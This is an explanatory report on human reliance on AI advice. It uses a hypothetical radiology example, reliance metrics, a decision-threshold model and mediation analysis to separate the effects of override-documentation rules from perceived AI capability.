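# Why people follow AI advice: separating the effect of compliance rules from the effect of perceived capability

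## What does it mean to rely on AI advice, and what could change it?

Doctors, loan officers and judges now make many of their decisions with an AI system's recommendation in front of them. They can usually accept or override it, and are responsible for the result either way. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know when people rely on such advice too heavily and when they ignore advice they should have taken. Reliance is harder to interpret when an organisation makes rules about the advice. If staff then follow the AI more often, they may be avoiding the negative consequences that the rule attaches to disagreement, or they may have come to think the AI is better at the task.

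In a hypothetical hospital, radiologists read chest scans with the help of an AI that marks whether each scan shows a suspicious nodule. At first they can disagree with the AI freely. Then management changes the reporting software so that anyone who rejects the AI's reading has to type a reason. Over the next six months, agreement with the AI rises from 82% of scans to 92%. Why does agreement rise?

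The figure has several possible explanations. Perhaps the radiologists think of the AI exactly as they did before, and on a borderline scan filling in the box isn't worth the trouble. Perhaps they took the box as a sign that management had checked the AI and found it reliable, and so thought better of the AI. Or perhaps six more months of working with the AI taught them how good it was, and agreement would have risen without the box. The hospital's best response depends on which explanation is true. If the typing deters people, the hospital can drop the box, or ask for a reason on acceptance too. If the radiologists think too highly of the AI, dropping the box may do very little, and they need to see figures on the AI's errors.

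Real guidance comes close to the invented hospital's rule. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American bodies that license and discipline doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). It says a doctor who departs from an AI's recommendation "should document the rationale behind the deviation" and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly, while a doctor who follows the recommendation should "be prepared to provide a rationale". The asymmetry is milder than in the invented hospital, because the guidance also calls for some record of how the doctor used any AI output and warns that following the AI without a rationale may fall below the standard of care. But a doctor on a busy shift still has more to write when disagreeing with the AI than when agreeing.

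### Reliance, trust and perceived capability

Reliance means acting on an AI's advice. It is a behaviour, so an observer can count it without asking people how they feel about the AI. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) also defines reliance as a behaviour, that of adhering to recommendations or overriding them.

Trust in an AI is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to its errors. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes this willingness from the act of following advice. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) use a similar, older definition from the automation literature, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

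People can rely on AI advice without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. A radiologist with forty scans left at the end of a shift may accept readings from an AI she doesn't trust. Her colleague may trust the AI but override it because he remembers the patient's earlier scan. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a scale of trust and intended belief correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

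Perceived capability is a person's belief about how often the AI is right on the task at hand. It is only one of the things trust depends on. A radiologist might believe that the AI is right on 95 scans in 100 and still be unwilling to depend on it, because the other five could be missed cancers in reports she signed.

Telling people how accurate an AI is does not necessarily determine how capable they think it is. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave crowdworkers identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, and told everyone that the source was 80% accurate. Between 62% and 67% of participants thought an AI would beat the average person at dating paintings, recognising cities from photographs and guessing incomes from census data, and on those tasks people changed their answers more often when the advice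 carried the AI label. For spotting sarcasm, 80% thought the human would do better, and people changed their answers more often when the advice carried the human label. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so the match across four tasks is only suggestive, but it makes perceived capability a serious candidate for explaining why reliance changes.

### Rules for the person and rules for the AI

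A compliance rule requires people to follow AI advice, or makes it harder or riskier not to. People who override the advice may have to give a written reason, as in the hospital, face an audit, or be legally liable if the override turns out badly. A rule binding the AI governs what the AI may do, such as when it must refuse a request or withhold its advice.

Policy proposals often include rules for both the AI and the clinician. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, proposes barring AI from independently performing acts that amount to practising medicine, which binds the AI. It also wants medical boards to require documentation of when clinicians "intervene, override, or reject AI outputs", which binds the clinician. This documentation is meant to prove that a doctor is really overseeing the system. Like the hospital's box, it could discourage overrides by making each one a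 chore. It could also encourage them, because a doctor with no overrides on file might look inattentive. The wording of a documentation rule isn't enough to predict which effect it will have.

Some AI tools leave little room for a compliance rule, because when no doctor reviews the output, a medical board has no doctor's overrides to regulate. The Federation of State Medical Boards has set up a workgroup that will concentrate on tools that perform clinical functions with limited or no direct supervision by a physician (FSMB, 2026).

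A rise in agreement would also mean different things under the two kinds of rule. Suppose the hospital places no new rule on its radiologists and instead sets the AI to give no advice on scans where it is often wrong. The remaining advice is more accurate, so radiologists who follow it more often are responding sensibly. The box doesn't improve the advice, so if it raises agreement, it does so for some other reason.

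In human-factors research on alarms, "compliance" means responding when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" means taking no action while it is silent. A pilot who pulls up at every terrain warning shows high compliance, and one who stops watching for terrain because no warning has sounded shows high reliance. From here on in this report, "compliance" means only obeying a rule, and "reliance" means acting on any advice, including an AI's finding that nothing is wrong.

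### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants, and to check it too little. Romeo and Conti distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the AI marks a harmless shadow as a nodule and the radiologist orders a biopsy. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when the AI leaves a real nodule unmarked and the radiologist misses it too. The hospital's box could make both errors more common, since reporting a nodule on an unmarked scan also counts as rejecting the AI's reading.

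A single error of either kind doesn't prove bias. A radiologist who follows an accurate AI will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, just as she would with an excellent colleague. A radiologist who sees that the shadow is harmless but signs off on the AI's reading to avoid the box has made a commission error, even though she judged the evidence correctly.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. These two factors resemble the main explanations in the hospital example, compliance rules and perceived capability, and affect behaviour in the same direction. But the evidence is indirect, because extra effort is not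 a rule, and a favourable attitude to AI in general is not a belief about its accuracy on this task.

### How researchers measure reliance

Most of the measures need two answers from each person, one before seeing the advice and one after. Suppose the hospital collects both for 100 scans and later learns the correct answers from biopsies and follow-up. The AI is right on 80 scans, and the radiologists' first readings are right on 70. Both are right on 60 scans and both are wrong on 10. They differ on the other 30, where the AI is right on 20 and the radiologists are right on 10. Before the box appears, the radiologists switch to the AI's answer on 12 of those 30 scans, 10 where it is right and 2 where it is wrong. They keep their first reading wherever it already matched the AI's.

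The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI / all decisions

Here it is (70 + 12) / 100, or 82%. Most of that figure has nothing to do with the advice, because the radiologists had reached the same reading on 70 scans before they saw what the AI made of them. The switch rate leaves those scans out:

switch rate = decisions changed to match the AI / decisions where the person first differed from the AI

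That gives 12 / 30, or 40%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses this formula. It also restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement, on the grounds that the other cases don't clearly show reliance on the system.

When people give a number or a probability in place of a yes or no, researchers can measure how far they move:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

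A radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 55%. Her weight of advice is (55 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the AI's. If she had moved away from the advice, to 20%, it would be −0.2. The measure can be extreme when the first answer is close to the advice, because the denominator is small. For example, a move from 78% to 70% against advice of 80% gives −4. Researchers therefore cap it, usually at 1. Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed values up to 5 to capture people who end up more confident than the advice.

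Averages of this measure can also mislead. A mean of 0.5 could result from everyone moving halfway toward the advice, or from half the people ignoring it and the other half adopting it fully. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people first decide whether to use the advice at all, and that those who use it treat AI and human advice similarly. An intervention could raise the average by getting more people to use the advice, or by getting those who use it to move closer to it.

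None of these three measures accounts for whether the advice was right. In 2023, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed two that do in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of correct advice that people adopt when their initial answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice that people reject when their initial answer was right.

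RAIR = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person ended right / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

RSR = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person ended right / all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Before the box, the radiologists' RAIR is 10 / 20, or 50%, and their RSR is 8 / 10, or 80%. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

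### Why agreement alone is not enough

After the box is introduced, agreement is 92%, so the radiologists now switch to the AI's answer on 22 of the 30 disputed scans. The agreement rate doesn't show which 22. The table compares the original figures with two possible cases.

| | Before the box | After: more advice of both kinds adopted | After: only more correct advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
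| Correct advice adopted (of 20) | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong advice adopted (of 10) | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Switch rate | 40% | 73% | 73% |
| RAIR | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| RSR | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 78% | 88% |

A manager could not use the agreement rate or the switch rate to tell the last two columns apart. But in one of them, the patients are no better off than before, and the radiologists have mostly stopped catching the AI's mistakes.

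The gap can be wider than this. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes 10 recommendations, 7 of them correct, to a person who follows 7, so agreement is 70%. If the person follows the 7 correct ones and overrides the rest, final accuracy is 100%. If the person follows all 3 wrong ones and overrides 3 of the correct ones, accuracy is 40%.

Final accuracy is a better guide, though it can flatter an intervention too. For a yes-or-no decision Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong have an expected accuracy of

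agreement × AI accuracy + (1 − agreement) × (1 − AI accuracy)

which rises steadily with agreement as long as the AI beats a coin toss. With the hospital's AI, right 80% of the time, radiologists who accepted and rejected readings at random would go from about 69% accuracy to about 75% as agreement rose from 82% to 92%. The management could announce an improvement. But the same radiologists would do better still by signing whatever the AI produced, and they could never get past 80% that way. The reason for keeping a doctor in the process is the hope of beating that figure, and only the last column of the table does.

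Interventions can make people agree with AI advice more often without any sign that they judge it better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), researchers added written explanations to AI advice based on several kinds of input. The share of trials in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the advice more often overall, with no detectable difference in the size of this effect between correct and wrong advice. In one comparison, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The researchers caution against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

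*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that set out to measure whether reliance was appropriate. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Eight reported agreement rates and eight reported switch rates, but Raees and Papangelis note that neither rate captures whether reliance was appropriate. Twenty of the experiments asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, and 20 tested lay people or crowdworkers.

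Few hospitals record a first reading before showing the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many workplaces the advice appears together with the case, and that asking for a first answer may itself change behaviour by anchoring people to it. A hospital whose software shows the AI's mark as soon as the scan opens can calculate an agreement rate and, once the truth is known, count the errors, but it cannot calculate a switch rate, RAIR or RSR, because these require a first reading. Even where a first reading exists, the box might affect it. A radiologist who expects to give way may look less hard at the scan to begin with, which would change the set of scans she first gets wrong.

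Good values of RAIR and RSR would still not answer the hospital's original question. The middle outcome in the table, where radiologists adopt more good advice and more bad advice, could result from making every disagreement a nuisance or from an inflated opinion of the AI. The better outcome could also have either cause. If the radiologists' mistaken objections are mostly half-hearted, a small nuisance would remove those and leave the sound objections standing, and so would a modest, justified rise in their opinion of the AI. To tell the explanations apart, the hospital would have to find out what its radiologists believe about the AI, or make disagreeing easier or harder without changing that belief.

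## How can a rule change behaviour while beliefs about the AI stay the same?

A radiologist deciding whether to order a follow-up scan has to judge how likely the patient is to have cancer and how likely cancer must be to justify the scan. Her opinion of the AI affects only the first judgement. A compliance rule can affect the second, because it makes some mistakes have worse consequences for her than others. She may then follow the AI more often even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

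Economic theory models this with recommendation-dependent preferences. A recommendation gives a person information, as in simpler models of advice, but it also sets a default, and the person may face a penalty for departing from it.

### The model

A person chooses between a safe action and a risky one without knowing whether the outcome will be good or bad. For the radiologist, the safe action is to order a follow-up, the risky action is to clear the patient, and the bad outcome is cancer. Following up a healthy patient costs c_I, and clearing a patient who has cancer costs c_II. Correct decisions cost nothing. If she puts the probability of cancer at p, then

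expected cost of following up = (1 − p) × c_I

expected cost of clearing = p × c_II

She clears the patient when clearing costs no more than following up, which works out as

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

The right-hand side is her threshold. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, it is 0.1, so she orders a follow-up whenever she thinks the chance of cancer is above one in ten.

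The model then adds an extra loss for errors that go against the AI's recommendation. Δ_II is the extra loss if the AI recommended a follow-up, she cleared the patient anyway, and the patient had cancer. Δ_I is the extra loss if the AI recommended clearing the patient, she ordered a follow-up anyway, and the patient was healthy. An error made in agreement with the AI costs what it always did. She now has a different threshold for each recommendation:

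after a risky recommendation: (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

after a safe recommendation: c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

A larger Δ_I raises the first threshold, so she clears more of the patients the AI would clear. A larger Δ_II lowers the second threshold, so she follows up more of the patients the AI would follow up. Both changes make her agree with the AI more often, but the patients don't benefit, because the true costs of the errors are still c_I and c_II and she now disregards some of her own evidence.

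The extra losses can come from institutions. A doctor who faces a malpractice claim has to defend her decision against accepted practice, and an AI reading that contradicts her makes that harder. A manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the screening software also recommended the candidate. Δ_II is probably larger than Δ_I in many jobs, since an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but seldom leads to a lawsuit. Similarly, a judge never finds out that a defendant she jailed was harmless, but she faces heavy blame if she releases a dangerous one against an algorithm's warning. Research on bail decisions in Kentucky is directly relevant to this idea.

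The losses can also be purely psychological. Suppose people compare each result with what the recommended action would have given them, and feel a shortfall λ times as strongly as a gain. They then choose exactly as if Δ_I were (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II were (λ − 1) × c_II. If λ is 2, an error made by going against the advice hurts twice as much as the same error made by following it. Some of the hospital's radiologists may have been deferring to the AI for this reason before management added the box, and comparing agreement before and after would measure only the box's additional effect.

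### Two causes, one choice

Suppose the AI has marked a scan, and a missed cancer and a false alarm each carry a loss of 1. After looking at the scan and the mark, the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 0.40. This is below her threshold of 0.5, so she clears the patient.

Now suppose the hospital announces that it will investigate any missed cancer that the AI had marked. The prospect of an investigation adds a loss of 1 (Δ_II = 1) to such a miss, so her threshold after a mark falls to 1/3. She still puts the chance of cancer at 0.40, but she orders the follow-up.

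Without the investigations, she would make the same choice if she came to believe the AI was more accurate. Suppose that, from her own reading of the scan, she estimates a 20% chance of cancer. She also believes that the AI is right 73% of the time, on healthy and sick patients alike, and that its errors are unrelated to hers. By Bayes' rule, the AI's mark should raise her estimate to 40%. If she believes the AI is right 83% of the time, the mark should raise it to 55%, which is above the ordinary threshold of 50%.

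| | Chance of cancer, in her view | Threshold | Expected cost of clearing | Expected cost of following up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Clear |
| Investigations after missed marks | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Follow up |
| No rule, higher opinion of the AI | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Follow up |

A manager who sees only the final column can't tell the last two rows apart, but the scans that the AI leaves unmarked would help. Investigations that cover only missed marks give the radiologist no new reason to agree when there is no mark. A higher opinion of the AI does give her a reason, because she now treats the absence of a mark as better evidence that the patient is healthy. Suppose her own reading of a scan suggests a 75% chance of cancer, and the AI leaves it unmarked. If she believes the AI is 73% accurate, her estimate falls to 53% and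 she follows up. If she believes it is 83% accurate, her estimate falls to 38% and she clears the patient. So a rule that penalises only one kind of override gives researchers a comparison that the hospital's box does not, since the box appears whichever way the radiologist disagrees.

The radiologist also has to type a reason in the box even when she is right, whereas an investigation follows only if the override turns out badly. The model can include this as a fixed loss d for any departure from the advice. The threshold then becomes (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II) after a safe recommendation and (c_I + d) / (c_I + c_II) after a risky one, within the limits of 0 and 1. If each error has a loss of 1 and d is 1/3, the threshold after a mark is 1/3, the same as with the investigations.

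The threat of an investigation and the effort of typing a sentence affect a confident radiologist differently. If she is certain that a shadow is harmless, the threat doesn't matter to her, however severe, because she doesn't expect to be wrong. But if the effort of typing (d) is larger than the burden an unnecessary follow-up places on her (c_I), she will order a follow-up that she knows to be pointless. The typing is small compared with the harm to the patient, but she doesn't bear that harm, and at the end of a long shift she may feel the typing more.

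### How a rule can act

A rule can raise reliance on AI by adding a disincentive to override it. There is good evidence that such disincentives affect behaviour, although the best of it concerns a disincentive to follow the AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images with AI recommendations. A personnel specialist would rate them, and the ratings would guide who was invited back at double pay. The specialist saw only final accuracy for one group, but for the other also saw how often each worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when these changes were hidden and 26.2% when they were visible, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

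Everyone had the same AI, and the visible group learned nothing new about its accuracy, so a lower opinion of the AI is an unlikely explanation. Some workers may have taken the counting of switches as a hint that the AI was often wrong. But all of them were told that the specialist would rate expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task, and other results suggest that workers worried about how using the AI would look. When Almog let workers choose a trait for their public feedback, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled if the feedback would also disclose their AI use. They had reason to worry, because rehired workers who rated others marked them down for using the AI. Three extra adopted recommendations lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

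The effect can occur even when being observed doesn't itself affect people's pay. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants learned that the AI was right 85% of the time. Those whose choices others could see still adopted its advice less often, which lowered their chance of a bonus. A hospital's log of overrides could therefore change behaviour even if the hospital never disciplines anyone over it.

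People also obey rules because they feel they ought to. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) gave participants a computer task in which they moved a circle to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. Each participant started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions stated a rule, to wait for green, but also explained that moving as fast as possible would earn the most. Nobody was watching, there was no penalty for jumping the light, and doing so hurt no one. Even so, 70% waited. The share was 58% among participants who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, so inattention may explain some of the waiting in the first group. After further experiments, Gächter and colleagues attributed most rule-following to an unconditional respect for rules and to beliefs about what other people do and approve of.

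In the model, a felt obligation of this sort would be part of d, because it discourages people from departing from the advice even when no manager penalises them for it. It is hard to guess from the traffic-light experiment how strong this obligation would be in a hospital. Participants who waited at the lights gave up their own money, whereas a radiologist who obeys against her judgement may harm a patient, and concern for others would then give her a reason to break the rule.

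A rule can also change beliefs, as when the radiologists take the box as a sign that management has found the AI reliable. Their estimates then change but their thresholds don't, as in the bottom row of the table. They could also draw the opposite conclusion, that management asks for reasons because it expects the AI to make mistakes and wants a record of them.

Finally, a rule can change how carefully people check. A radiologist has reason to study a scan closely only if doing so might change her decision. Suppose that after the AI marks a scan, she expects a close look to leave her probability estimate somewhere between 0.35 and 0.60. That could change her decision if her threshold for ordering a follow-up is 0.5, but if a rule lowers the threshold to 1/3, she will order the follow-up whatever she finds and has little reason to look. She will then have less evidence of her own about the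 patient, though she thinks no better of the AI. Requiring written reasons could instead make her look harder, because she needs something to write, but the extra effort may not improve anything. Almog's workers took about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answers when their use of the AI was visible, and those answers were no more accurate.

Over months, a rule that began as a nuisance may also raise perceived capability. A radiologist who has stopped checking marked scans catches fewer of the AI's mistakes, so the AI comes to look more accurate to her. A survey taken six months after the rule change could therefore find a higher opinion of the AI, even though that opinion did not cause the original change in behaviour.

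### Predictions that tell them apart

The hospital could let radiologists make some decisions in private, with no box to fill in and no record of overrides. It could instead lift the rule, or keep it and ask the radiologists to forecast how often the AI will be right, paying them for accurate forecasts. If the rule raised reliance, the results of these tests should depend on how it did so.

| How the rule raised reliance | In private, cost-free choices | After the hospital lifts the rule | In paid forecasts of the AI's accuracy |
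|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding became costly | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | No change |
| People felt obliged to comply | Effect may survive | Effect fades, perhaps slowly | No change |
| People took the rule as a sign that the AI is good | Effect survives | Effect survives until experience corrects it | Forecasts rise |
| People checked less | Depends on when they learn the choice is private | Effect fades as checking recovers | No change at first |

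Making decisions private is a good test of whether radiologists agree with the AI because they fear other people's reactions. If agreement falls back to its old level as soon as nobody is looking and the box is gone, their opinion of the AI never improved. If the increase persists in private, it is harder to interpret, because it could come from a sense of duty as easily as from a belief in the AI. More than half of the participants in the traffic-light experiments obeyed while anonymous and alone. Timing also matters, because a radiologist who learns that a decision is private only after a hurried look at the scan has already missed the evidence she would have needed to disagree.

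A hospital can lift the rule without setting up an experiment. The rule's burden ends when the rule is lifted, while a radiologist's belief about the AI should last until they see enough errors to revise it. But habits also last, and if radiologists took the rule's introduction as an endorsement of the AI, they may take its removal as a warning. The hospital would do better to lift the rule for a randomly chosen half of the staff and tell them the choice was random, so that the removal gives them no information about the AI.

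Forecasts come closest to measuring perceived capability itself. The hospital could ask each radiologist what share of the next 50 scans the AI will read correctly, and pay according to

payment = A − B × (forecast − actual share)²

where A and B are fixed amounts. If she wants to maximise her average payment, her best forecast is the share she really expects. Overstating it by 10 percentage points to please management would cost her B × 0.01 on average. An ordinary survey question has no such cost, and staff under a rule that favours the AI have an obvious reason to speak well of it.

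The hospital should ask each radiologist for a separate forecast of how often the AI is right on scans where the two of them disagree. Those are the only scans on which she can override it, and her view of who tends to be right on them can change even if her opinion of the AI's overall accuracy stays the same. The hospital should also make clear that the question is about the AI working alone, because a radiologist who forecasts the accuracy of the final reports is partly forecasting her own performance.

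Researchers can also ask the radiologist for the probability p in each case. If she reports 0.40 after a mark and orders a follow-up, her threshold must have moved. If she reports 0.55, her estimate has moved, and the accuracy forecast can help show whether the cause is the AI's reputation or a less careful look at the scan. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recorded beliefs in this way before and after an AI recommended "over 21" or "under 21" for an image. On average, participants' beliefs hardly moved when the advice confirmed what they already thought likely, and moved more when it contradicted them. A hospital that collected probabilities mainly on scans where the radiologist and the AI agreed might therefore find no change in belief, even if the AI's reputation had improved considerably.

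### When the AI should say nothing

If penalties make people follow advice too readily, an organisation can give less of it. To see why this could help, suppose a doctor has a score from examining a patient and an AI has one from the patient's scan. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The patient is ill whenever the scores add up to 1 or more. Needless treatment and missed illness are equally bad.

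The doctor working alone treats patients whose examination score is above 0.5, and is wrong 25% of the time. The AI working alone from the scan has the same error rate. Suppose the AI now advises the doctor, recommending treatment whenever its own score is above 0.5. If she is free to weigh that advice, she will treat patients with examination scores above 0.25 when the AI recommends treatment, and only those above 0.75 when it doesn't. Her error rate falls to 12.5% because her decision now draws on both scores.

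If the penalties for mistaken overrides then become so heavy that she never risks one, she follows the AI every time. The error rate goes back up to 25% because she no longer acts on what she learned from the examination. In other settings, people do even worse with the advice than they would have done without it.

Suppose instead that the AI gives no recommendation when its score is between 0.25 and 0.75, which happens for half the patients, and that the doctor can decide those cases herself without penalty. She still obeys the AI for the other half. The overall error rate again falls to 12.5%, even though the penalties for disobeying a recommendation remain. In the cases left to the doctor, she is wrong 12.5% of the time, whereas the AI's recommendation would have been wrong 37.5% of the time. That recommendation would have contained little information, but she would have had to follow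 it.

If silence carries no penalty, the designer can always find a way of giving and withholding advice that does at least as well as the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. To find it, the designer needs some knowledge of how strongly people react to the penalties and of what they know that the AI doesn't. The argument also depends on the person and the organisation agreeing on how bad each error is. If radiologists worried less about missed cancers than the hospital thinks they should, extra deference to the AI's marks might improve their decisions.

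Withholding the AI's advice harms people who face no penalty and already use the advice well. If the AI supplies a numerical risk score, withholding some of the scores can only leave them worse informed. If the penalty comes from the hospital's own box, the hospital should therefore remove the box before it tries withholding advice. Withholding makes more sense when the penalty comes from something the hospital can't change, such as malpractice law.

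*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) offers some experimental support for designing advice around the people who receive it. In a pre-registered online hiring game, the algorithm had each applicant's personality type and the participant knew the role. Participants whose recommendations were designed around their likely behaviour did better than those who received the algorithm's best predictions, and better than either the person or the algorithm alone. The experiment varied the design of the advice but not the penalty for departing from it, so the gain could have come from more useful information without changing anyone's threshold.

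## What does a mediation analysis estimate, and what must be assumed?

Paid forecasts could show the hospital that its rule raised the radiologists' opinion of the AI, but not how much of the extra agreement came from that higher opinion. A radiologist might think slightly better of the AI and still defer to it mainly because she dislikes typing reasons. Mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for splitting the effect of a treatment, such as a rule, into a part that passes through a mediator and a part that doesn't. A mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome, and the candidate here is perceived capability.

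Suppose a hospital group randomly picks half of its radiologists and makes them type a reason whenever they reject the AI's reading. The other half can override it freely. After learning whether the rule applies to them, but before reading any scans, all the radiologists make a paid forecast of the percentage of scans the AI will read correctly. The hospital group then measures how often each radiologist follows the AI on scans where she first disagreed with it. On average, radiologists without the rule expect the AI to be right on 70% of scans and follow it 50% of the time, while those with the rule expect 75% and follow it 65% of the time.

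### Direct and indirect effects

Potential outcomes are the results that one person would have under different conditions, including conditions the person never experiences. The table shows these outcomes for a radiologist who matches the averages.

| How often she follows the AI | If she expects it to be right on 70% of scans | If she expects it to be right on 75% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 50% | 54% |
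| With the rule | 61% | 65% |

If she works without the rule, her forecast is 70% and the group observes that she follows the AI 50% of the time. If she works with it, her forecast is 75% and the group observes that she follows the AI 65% of the time. Nobody ever observes the other two figures. One of them, the 61%, is how often she would follow the AI if she had the rule but kept the opinion she would have held without it.

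*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) defines the effects in the following notation. Let t be 1 with the rule and 0 without it. M(t) is the opinion a person would hold under rule status t, and Y(t, m) is how often that person would follow the AI with rule status t and opinion m.

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

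natural direct effect = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))

controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

The total effect is 65 − 50, or 15 points. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing her opinion from 70% to 75%, as the rule would, while holding her rule status fixed. It is 4 points in either row. The natural direct effect is the effect of adding the rule while holding her opinion fixed. It is 11 points in either column. When the two effects differ between rows or columns, the total is the indirect effect in one row plus the direct effect at the opinion she would hold in the other row.

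The controlled direct effect is the effect of the rule when everyone's opinion of the AI is set to the same chosen value. A hospital that planned to publish the AI's error figures could use it to estimate how much the rule would still matter once every radiologist believed the AI was, say, 80% accurate. In the natural effects, each radiologist keeps an opinion she would have formed herself, so opinions can vary between radiologists.

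None of these definitions refers to the burden of overriding. The direct effect is whatever doesn't pass through perceived capability, so the 11 points may include the nuisance of typing, a felt duty to comply and less careful checking. A hospital that attributed all 11 points to the box's deterrent effect might remove the box and find that some of the effect remained.

The notation also requires two assumptions. The first is that one radiologist's behaviour doesn't depend on whether her colleague has the rule, which is doubtful if they share a reading room and discuss the software. The second is that an opinion of 75% has the same effect wherever it came from. If radiologists give more weight to an opinion based on their own experience than to one they inferred from a management memo, Y(t, m) has no single value.

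### The product of coefficients

The usual way to estimate an indirect effect comes from Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*. It uses three regressions, each of which fits a straight line to the data:

following = i₁ + c × rule + error

perceived capability = i₂ + a × rule + error

following = i₃ + c′ × rule + b × perceived capability + error

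In the experiment c is 15 and a is 5. Suppose that, among radiologists with the same rule status, each extra point of perceived capability goes with 0.8 points more following, so b is 0.8. The indirect effect is then

a × b = 5 × 0.8 = 4 points

and the direct effect, c′, is the remaining 11. With straight-line regressions, c − c′ always gives the same answer as a × b.

Researchers following this recipe traditionally checked that c, a and b all differed from zero before claiming mediation. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto point out that the check on c is unnecessary, because an indirect effect can exist even when the total effect is zero. For example, some radiologists might take the box as a hint that management expects the AI to make mistakes, which could lower perceived capability by 5 points and therefore following by 4. If the bother of typing raised following by 4, the total effect would be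 zero even though the box had an indirect effect through perceived capability.

The estimate of 4 points also needs a margin of error. Suppose the standard errors are 2 for a and 0.3 for b. A standard approximation then gives the product a standard error of about 2.2 and a symmetric 95% interval from −0.3 to 8.3. But the product of two uncertain numbers usually has a lopsided distribution, which a bootstrap allows for. The analyst samples radiologists from the original group with replacement, so some may appear twice and others not at all. She reruns the regressions, multiplies a by b, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the products form the interval, which here would run from about 0.4 to 9.2 and exclude zero. She should resample radiologists rather than individual scans, because decisions by the same radiologist resemble each other and are not independent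 evidence.

Mediation analysis became routine in social psychology. In *Establishing a Causal Chain*, Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005) wrote that the typical article in a leading journal shows an effect and then uses mediation analysis to explain it. They argued that experiments that manipulate the mediator are often more informative. A bootstrap interval doesn't address their concern because it accounts only for sampling error. We still have to assume that b measures the effect of opinion on behaviour.

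### When the rule changes how much opinions matter

The table above assumes that an extra point of perceived capability has the same effect with and without the rule, but the effect may differ. If typing is enough of a nuisance, radiologists may accept the AI's advice on borderline scans however capable they think it is, so their opinions of it matter less. Suppose the slope is 0.8 without the rule and 0.4 with it. The averages in the two groups can stay the same, but the unobserved figure in the bottom row changes.

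| How often she follows the AI | If she expects it to be right on 70% of scans | If she expects it to be right on 75% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 50% | 54% |
| With the rule | 63% | 65% |

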